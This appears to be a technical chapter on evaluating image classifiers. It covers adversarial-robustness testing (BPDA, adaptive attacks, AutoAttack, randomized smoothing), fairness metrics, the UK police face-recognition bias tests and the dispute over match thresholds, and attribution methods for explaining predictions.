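Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations whose designers had claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed around the masking broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models the designers had chosen. Some of the defences used steps like the rounding above. Others added randomness, which an attacker can handle by averaging the gradient over many random draws,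 or used such long chains of computation that the gradient shrank to almost zero or became extremely large.

A robustness evaluation is suspect if an attack that takes a single large step beats one that takes many small steps, or if an attack without access to gradients beats one that has it. Another check is to run the attack with a very large budget. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. If robust accuracy under PGD is 40% at that budget, the attack is broken. Such checks are easy to automate. *Auto-ART* (2026), for instance, describes a testing framework that screens models before the main evaluation, with a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results.

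### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. BPDA with a stand-in for the rounding step is an example. By 2020, most researchers proposing new defences knew that they should try such attacks, but they often tried them half-heartedly or chose poor ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluations. Adaptive attacks have also defeated reported defences for language models.

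The designer of a defence is best placed to attack it but has an interest in seeing the attack fail. Wang (2026) makes a conscientious attempt in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. The defence classifies an image by its distance from typical examples of each class, some of which it builds from the network's own all-or-nothing choices on the current batch of images. Wang points out that a small change to an image can abruptly switch a choice, so testing with ordinary gradient attacks would overstate the defence's robustness. Wang therefore generates attacks on several substitute models, including the original classifier without the defence, and combines them with standard attacks. This is a much better test than PGD alone, but an outsider might still find a substitute that Wang did not think of.

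### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and because each is different by design, they can't serve as a common benchmark. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack as a standard first test, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that don't need the tester to set a step size, which removes a common cause of accidentally weak attacks. The third looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between classes. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

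The two PGD versions use different losses because the usual one can fail on a very confident network. Suppose a network's raw scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the network's answers unchanged, but the probability of the correct class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. The alternative loss is a ratio:

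$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the scores above it gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication.

The paper on the RobustBench benchmark reports that, in almost all cases, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original publications, and some of the reductions were drastic. One published defence listed on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 93.79% on CIFAR-10 but a robust accuracy of 0.26%. Three others on the list have robust accuracies of 1.35% or less.

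AutoAttack can overestimate a network's robustness, so RobustBench restricts which networks it accepts. In general, a network must have non-zero gradients, use no randomness, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder. They make an exception for methods with provable guarantees. The leaderboard also ranks networks by the best known estimate of their robust accuracy, which may come from an adaptive attack.

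Adaptive attacks have shown that some defended networks are less robust than the networks they were built from. One defence, based on a neural differential equation, added a component to a network with a robust accuracy of 66.56%. AutoAttack put the result at 71.28%, but the figure fell to 64.20% when testers also used adversarial images made for the original network. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that flattens small variations in a network's activations, appeared to raise the best CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA reduced that to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes, RobustBench shows an apparent rise from 42.66% to 44.78% and a corrected figure of 42.25%.

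These corrections are easy to overlook. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 networks from the leaderboard, uses the uncorrected AutoAttack figures. It therefore ranks MeanSparse as the most robust method on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The leading scores

The table gives RobustBench's best known figures for some of its leading networks as of late 2026, with earlier and ordinary networks for comparison. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 per pixel value for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

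| Test | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Leader: WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | The 2018 network of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Leader: Swin-L with MIMIR (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 from the Robustness library (2019) | 62.56% | 29.22% |
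| ImageNet | ResNet-50 with ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |

All the robust networks in the table get their robustness from some form of adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has altered. The top CIFAR-10 network was also trained on 300 million synthetic images. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 3% of its range can still make it misclassify more than a quarter of the test images.

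New entries to the leaderboard have slowed, and Bunzel notes that the latest dates from 2024. The leaderboard also omits some strong results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, more than eleven points above the listed leader, using a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

Small differences near the top of the ImageNet leaderboard mean little. The first two networks are 0.12 points apart, or six images out of 5,000. The second, a Swin-L network, scored 59.56% on the leaderboard but 62.3% on a random sample of 1,000 images that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used to check their models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Sampling error on 1,000 images is about 1.5 points in either direction, so this 2.7-point gap is not very surprising. A tester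 comparing two networks should run both on the same images and report the number of images.

The ImageNet leader has undergone some adaptive testing, but its own designers ran the tests. *MIMIR* (2023) describes two attacks aimed at the method, one of which exploits the quantity that its training penalises. That attack did slightly better than standard PGD, and neither reduced robustness significantly. Given the history above, independent replication of this result would be reassuring.

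### Certification by randomized smoothing

Certification proves that no change to an input within a stated size can alter the network's answer, so the result does not depend on how good an attack is. The first method to do this for networks large enough for ImageNet was the form of randomized smoothing that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) presented in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

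The method builds a new classifier out of an existing network. To classify an image, it makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of each copy, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives this answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change for any alteration with an L2 size below

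$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the tester knows only $p_A$, the cautious assumption is that the runner-up has all the rest, and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

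The proof works because a small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so most of the shifted cloud overlaps the original. For a given $p_A$, the worst possible network has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that network, a shift of size $d$ reduces the probability of the top answer from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, this probability reaches one half when $d$ is 0.64, and for any other network with the same $p_A$ it stays at least as high. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so a tester could in principle certify a system with only black-box access, if the system accepts enough queries.

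The tester has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample of noisy copies. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same answer, the tester can be 95% confident only that $p_A$ is above about 0.88, and the certified radius falls to just under 0.6. Even if all 1,000 get the same answer, the certified radius cannot exceed about 1.37, because the sample cannot rule out a small share of other answers. Adding more noise can also reduce the radius. A network that gives its top answer on 99% of copies with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a radius of 0.58, but if $\sigma = 1$ blurs the picture so much that $p_A$ drops to 0.7, the radius is only 0.52.

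Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet test images against changes of L2 norm up to 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% by using a separate image-generating model to remove the noise added by the certification method before classifying the images.

A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong, so testers should count only images that are both certified and correctly classified. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, so a company that skips the noisy copies to save time loses the guarantee. It holds only for the images the tester certified, and only with the stated confidence.

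It is also tied to one measure of size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who changes all of them equally within an L2 radius of 0.64 can change each by about 3 levels out of 255, well below the leaderboard's budget of 8. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so the same radius allows a change of less than half a level each.

Other methods certify L-infinity budgets directly by tracking the range of values that each layer can produce. RobustBench includes one such network on CIFAR-10, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. For the leaderboard's top network, 73.71% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. But the certified network's ordinary accuracy is 44.73%, which would be too low for most uses.

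### Natural and physical changes

Few attackers edit pixels by a few intensity levels each, and most changes to a deployed network's inputs do not come from attackers. The evidence is mixed on whether resistance to small, worst-case changes predicts resistance to other kinds.

Adversarially trained networks can do worse than an ordinary network on foggy images. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network, which has no resistance to adversarial examples, classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog reduces contrast across the whole picture, which is a large change by any of the usual measures and very different from the changes used to train those networks.

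Adversarially trained networks compare more favorably with ordinary ones over a wider set of corruptions, including noise and blur. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network averages 73.46% accuracy and one of the adversarially trained networks 82.82%, though extra training data may account for some of that difference. A network designed to handle corruptions scores highest, at 92.78%. On ImageNet, a network trained against L-infinity attacks averages 36.09%, slightly worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 at 39.48%. A tester who cares about bad weather or a cheap camera should therefore test on those conditions directly.

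Robustness under one budget sometimes carries over to another. The billion-parameter network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* was trained against L-infinity attacks, but it also beat earlier networks trained against L-infinity attacks by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 points under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes.

Physical attacks are further from the usual tests. Suppose printed glasses cover 5% of a face image that is 112 pixels wide and 112 high, and change each colour value there by half its range. The L-infinity size of the change is 0.5, about 16 times the CIFAR-10 budget. Its L2 size is about 22, or 34 times the certified radius in the example above. A model could score perfectly on either test and still fail every time against the glasses. Physical attacks are harder in other respects, because the change has to survive different angles,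 distances and lighting. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) showed that this is possible by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which made a classifier misread it in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car.

If the benefits agency's app accepts only live photographs, its testers need to have people wear printed patterns or hold up pictures in front of a camera. The specification's limit of 1% successful fraud should refer to those trials.

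Robust networks may also place the boundaries between categories differently from people, and tests that only alter existing photographs would not reveal this. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "garbage truck". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers in the experiment matched the participants' choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

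The figures near 50% reflect less badly on the classifiers than they seem to, because the two classifiers in each pair always gave opposite answers and people had to pick one, so the pair's rates had to add up to 100%. The figures do show that none of the four classifiers was consistently closer to human judgement than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

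## Measuring error gaps between demographic groups

A test for demographic bias compares a network's error rates on ordinary inputs between groups, whereas a robustness test searches for inputs on which the network fails. The tester must decide which rates ought to be equal, since common definitions of fairness conflict, and must recruit enough people in each group that a few unusual cases don't determine the result.

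### Three definitions of fairness

Fairness between groups can mean equal selection rates, equal error rates (both false positive and false negative), or equal predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct.

Suppose a system flags possible fraud in two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate, the share who committed fraud, is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The designers want a predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups.

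| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who committed fraud | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Honest people flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The designers have no freedom left to change the last row. The false negative rate fixes how many guilty people the system flags, and the predictive value then fixes how many people it flags in total. The rest of those flagged are honest. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the general relation, with $p$ for the base rate and PPV for the predictive value:

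$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

An honest person in group A is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group B. The designers could instead accept a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. In group B the system would then flag 160 honest people and 160 guilty ones, so only half of its flags there would be correct, compared with 80% in group A. Either way, the system would flag the two groups at different rates.

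Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are true positives. The average score in a group then equals its base rate. If $x$ is the average score of the group's true positives and $y$ that of its true negatives,

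$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y, \quad \text{and so} \quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y}{1-x}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in two groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless the score is perfect. In that case $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, and the fraction on the right is undefined.

The conflict matters less when the groups' base rates are closer or the system makes fewer errors. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.45, the fraud system's false positive rates would be 20% and 16.4%. With the original base rates but a predictive value of 0.99 and a false negative rate of 0.01, they would be 1% and 0.25%. The base rates may also be wrong. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, arrest records exaggerate that group's base rate of offending.

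Which definition to use depends on who a mistake would harm. An innocent person has most reason to care about the false positive rate, while an investigator deciding how far to trust a flag needs the predictive value. Most official testing of face recognition has focused on the two error rates.

### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made the problem widely known. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by skin type, and ran them through commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Overall error rates were between 6.3% and 12.1%, but they ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Comparing only men with women, or only lighter with darker skin, would have understated the gap.

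These figures are for guessing gender, so they don't show how often face recognition fails. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In one set of good-quality photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did not have high false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. Some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps.

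In September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the ranking of algorithms in NIST's one-to-one matching test had changed but the demographic differences remained. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) repeats a figure from the Federation of American Scientists that, in the top-performing system as of March 2025, false matches were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

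A ratio of that size partly reflects the choice of groups. If testers divide people by region, sex and age and compare the worst group with the best, adding groups can only increase the ratio or leave it unchanged. The lowest rate may also be based on very few errors. A test of police software in the United Kingdom provides enough detail to check for both problems.

### The test of the UK police software

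The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera, and software from the company Cognitec looks for similar faces. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. The National Physical Laboratory, a UK measurement institute, ran the test and describes it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

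The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, some from agencies for actors and extras and others from the police cadets. It mixed their reference photographs with about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The person in the submitted picture was on file in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match was therefore a false positive.

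With no threshold, the software returns the most similar faces whether or not the right person is among them. In this setting, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, with almost no difference between groups. The gaps appear when the software returns only faces that score above a threshold.

| Threshold | Correct matches, all | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
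|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The last four columns show false positive rates. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate for Black people was 5.5% overall, but 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. For Asian people, the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

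Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive but lowered the correct match rate to 87% for Black people, 91% for white people and 98% for Asian people. Black men had the lowest rate, 83%, even though they had few false positives at 0.8. A higher threshold therefore mainly protects Black women and Asian people from false suspicion, but makes police more likely to miss Black men who are on file.

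Those two errors harm different people. A false match can make a suspect of someone in the database who resembles the unknown person in the CCTV picture, but it barely affects the unknown person. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, though it does not harm the person on file.

The false positive gap also affects predictive value. Suppose that 30% of searches in every group concern someone on file. At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a white woman that returned any face would include the right one more than 99% of the time, compared with 81% for a Black woman. Because the base rates are equal in this example, no mathematical conflict prevents the software from treating the groups alike.

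### Sampling error in small groups

A standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate because of who happened to take part. The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For Black women at a threshold of 0.8, the laboratory reports a false positive rate of 9.9% and a standard error of 2.6 points, so the plausible range is roughly 5% to 15%.

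This error is larger than the number of searches would suggest. The test included 60 Black women, with about 10 searches each. If the roughly 590 searches were independent, the standard error would be only 1.2 points. But a woman who resembles someone in the database probably does so in most of her photographs. With $n$ searches in total, $m$ searches per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between searches for the same person, the standard error is approximately

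$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-\text{FPR})}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

The reported error corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. The 590 searches then contain about as much information as 130 searches for 130 different women. A tester with a limited budget should therefore recruit more people before taking more photographs of each one.

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the software produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This ratio is much less certain than the existence of a gap, because the test ran only about 800 searches for white women, and their false positive rate of 0.1% amounts to about one search. A second false positive would have halved the ratio, and none would have made it infinite. The difference between the two rates,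 9.8 percentage points, is almost four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

The absence of false positives at 0.9 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If all the searches for Black women were independent, finding none would rule out a false positive rate above about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. If every search for the same woman gave the same result, the test would amount to 60 observations and could rule out only rates above about 5%. The actual bound is probably between these two.

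Making more comparisons also increases the chance of finding a difference where none exists. The laboratory compared groups by sex, ethnicity, age and combinations of sex and ethnicity, and counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. For the difference in correct matches between Black and white people, that probability was 3.3%. A common correction for making three comparisons between ethnic groups would lower the threshold to 1.7%, and the difference would no longer be significant. The laboratory decided against such corrections because they make it easier to miss real differences. That is reasonable for a safety test, but it leaves the gap between Black and white people less certain than the one between Asian people and the other two groups, which is significant with or without the correction.

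### When fairness metrics disagree

Which threshold looks fairer can depend on whether the gap between groups is measured as a difference or a ratio. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.75 raises the false positive rate from 5.5% to 23.7% for Black people and from 0.04% to 2.4% for white people. The difference grows from about 5 percentage points to 21, while the ratio falls from well over 100 to about 10. An auditor who reported only the ratio could present the lower threshold as an improvement, although it would produce many more false matches in both groups.

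Metrics that combine both kinds of error add another choice. The fairness discrepancy rate, which de Freitas Pereira and Marcel proposed for biometric systems, takes the largest difference between any two groups in false positive rates, $D_{FP}$, and in false negative rates, $D_{FN}$:

$$\text{FDR} = 1 - \bigl[\alpha\,D_{FP} + (1-\alpha)\,D_{FN}\bigr]$$

A value of 1 means no gap, and $\alpha$ sets how much false positives count. For the three ethnic groups in the police test, a threshold of 0.9 gives $D_{FP} = 0$ and $D_{FN} = 0.110$, while 0.8 gives $D_{FP} = 0.055$ and $D_{FN} = 0.007$. If the two errors count equally, the score is 0.945 at 0.9 and 0.969 at 0.8, so the lower threshold looks fairer. The higher threshold looks fairer only if false positives make up more than about 65% of the weight.

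*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which found that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. If a certificate reports only one number, the result can therefore depend as much on the metric as on the software. Publishing every group's error rates, with standard errors and the threshold, would let readers calculate whichever metric they prefer. They would still have to decide which errors matter most, which was the real source of disagreement in the police case.

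### From the test set to the real database

Error rates from a search of 180,000 photographs don't directly apply to a search of 19 million. A larger database contains more people who might resemble the person in the picture. Its demographic makeup also affects the error rate, because most false matches are between people of the same sex and ethnic group.

The test set contained about 30,000 photographs from each of the six groups. If the real database followed the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, about 1% of its photographs would show Black women and 13% white women. A search for a Black woman would then cover about 190,000 photographs from her own group, and a search for a white woman about 2.5 million. If all false matches came from the same group and each photograph carried an independent risk, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 would rise from 9.9% to about 49% for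 Black women and from 0.1% to about 8% for white women. This calculation is rough, especially because the 0.1% is based on so few errors, but it suggests that the ratio between the two groups' rates could be much smaller in the real system than in the test, and the difference much larger.

Repeated photographs complicate the comparison further. The 180,000 custody photographs show only about 116,000 people, because some had been in custody more than once. The laboratory notes that police databases often contain repeats, which improve the chance of finding the right person, but they also give someone with many arrests more chances of a false match. Groups with equal numbers of photographs may also have unequal numbers of people. If the 30,000 photographs of Black women showed fewer individuals than the 30,000 of white women, a search among them would have had fewer different faces to confuse,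 and the test would have understated the gap.

The result also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory first gave each group equal weight among searches for people not on file. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the highest-ranked false candidates and white men made up 4%. The laboratory then reweighted the searches to match arrests but kept the balanced set of reference photographs.

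| Group | Share of arrests | Share of highest-ranked false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 27% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 9% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 16% |
| White women | 13.3% | 14% |
| White men | 69.2% | 29% |

The laboratory concludes that the demographics of the people searched for can affect the outcome more than bias in the software. That is true of each group's share of all false candidates, but Black women still appear about nine times as often as their share of searches would suggest, and white men less than half as often. Reweighting changes how many people in each group are affected, but not the software's unequal error rates.

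Picture quality is probably the biggest difference between the test and police work. Most of the test photographs were sharp, with the face turned towards the camera and about 200 pixels between the eyes. Faces in CCTV pictures may be blurred or partly hidden, which tends to lower the scores of correct matches. The test cannot show how large the gaps would be on such pictures.

### The threshold goes up and comes down

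Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the test results became public. According to Wilding and Boffey, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

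That fall doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. If the new threshold was 0.9 and police pictures gave the same results as those in the test, all the remaining matches would be correct, and the threshold would have kept 92% of the correct matches available. About 15% of searches would then have had a correct match to find, so the other 41 points of the original 56% would have been false leads. But if poor pictures lowered the scores of correct matches, many of the lost leads could have been real. Police could have found out by following up a sample of matches that scored between the two thresholds and counting how many identified the right person.

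According to DESIblitz, the police chiefs' lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to "best protect the public" and argued that training and existing safeguards dealt with the bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match.

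The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold. The Home Office's summary gives a correct-match rate of over 99% at the police setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, based on the test results. At a threshold of 0.75, more than a third of searches for Black women who were not on file returned someone else, although the summary describes the bias as affecting "a limited set of circumstances".

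Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and received the final report in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did not hear of it until late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

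### Testing the replacement

The Home Office had meanwhile bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same 401 people and the same numbers of searches. The Idemia algorithm uses a different scoring scale. Every correct match scored at least 3,981, and no false match scored above 3,051. At any threshold between those scores, the algorithm made no errors for any group.

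Outside that range, gaps reappeared. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 5% overall, 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant. At 7,727, which reduced correct matches to 95% overall, the algorithm correctly matched 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

The new algorithm looks better than the old one, even allowing for the choice of threshold. At an overall false positive rate of 2%, its false positive rates were 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. The old algorithm, at an overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women.

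A perfect result may also mean that the test was too easy. The laboratory identified the error-free range from the same photographs it used to measure the errors, so a fair check would need new people and lower-quality photographs. Blurred photographs would probably lower the scores of correct matches, and a database of 19 million would raise the highest score among false matches. Both changes would narrow the range and could eliminate it. With only 60 Black women, the test could also have missed an error rate of a few percent at a given threshold.

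Official claims about the new algorithm have become stronger since the test. In December 2025 the Home Office said the algorithm had settings with no significant demographic variation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the algorithm "without bias", which the test cannot establish. It also says that forces will be able to adopt the algorithm from 2027, whereas the department had told Wilding and Boffey that it expected the algorithm to be operational in 2026.

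People will still set the threshold after the software is replaced. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's results and other evidence, but that police may consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again want more leads, they could lower the threshold into the range where the gaps return.

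### The inspectors and the proposed law

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine how forces use these searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors published their report on 11 November 2026 and counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. That share is higher than the 56% that police recorded before they briefly raised the threshold, though the two figures may not cover the same searches.

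The Home Office had relied on human review as its main safeguard. A trained operator and then an investigator had to compare the faces, and police had to find other evidence before acting. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the inspectors' evidence that these checks did not always happen. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had submitted pictures that were blurred or contained several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

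These findings weaken the case for a low threshold. A reviewer can reject a false match, but the comparison may be difficult because the software selected that face from millions for its resemblance to the person in the picture. If review catches the same share of false matches in every group, it reduces the number of people wrongly investigated but leaves the ratio between groups unchanged. The laboratory did not test human review, so its figures do not show whether reviewers do better or worse with some groups.

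The inspectors also said the law had not kept up with the technology. On 4 November, a week before their report, the government had announced plans for legislation in its reply to a public consultation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a new independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Police technology would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system if it broke the rules.

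The proposals leave out much of what a tester would need to know. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plans but asks how national technical standards will emerge, who will judge whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough resources. The government has not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill that would contain the new rules. A requirement to test for bias would not have prevented the dispute over the current software, because the Home Office had commissioned a test and the police knew the results when they lowered the threshold. To prevent a repeat, the rules would also have to specify how large a gap is acceptable, at which threshold, and who may change that threshold.

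## Checking whether explanations of single predictions reveal the fault

The tests of the UK police software measured how often it produced false matches for each group, but did not identify what in the photographs caused them. People who want to know why a network made a particular error often start with an attribution map, which scores each part of an input for its contribution to one prediction. These maps are hard to check because nobody knows in advance what the network used. Some of the most informative tests of these maps therefore use networks in which researchers have planted a fault.

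### How attribution maps work

The simplest map shows the gradient of a class score $S$ with respect to each pixel, $\partial S/\partial x_i$. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. An attacker computes almost the same gradient to decide how to alter an image.

The gradient can miss the reason for a prediction. Suppose a network's pneumonia score depends only on the brightness of one patch of an X-ray. The score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 1 for anything brighter. At a brightness of 0.8, the gradient is zero, even though the patch alone determines the score.

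Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image $\bar x$, often a black one, to the real image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, which for pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar x + \alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the X-ray example, the gradient is 2 for the first five-eighths of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1.25. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1, the whole score. In general, the pixels' scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. With a black baseline, however, every black pixel gets a score of zero because $x_i - \bar x_i$ is zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark.

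Shapley-value methods, of which SHAP is the best known, divide the output among the inputs by adding them one at a time. Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants from a test result and the name of their college. To leave an input out, the method replaces it with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores. An applicant gets 10 with neither input, 30 with only the test result, 20 with only the college, and 60 with both. The test result's Shapley value is its average effect over the two possible orders:

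$$\phi_{\text{test}} = \tfrac12(30-10) + \tfrac12(60-20) = 30$$

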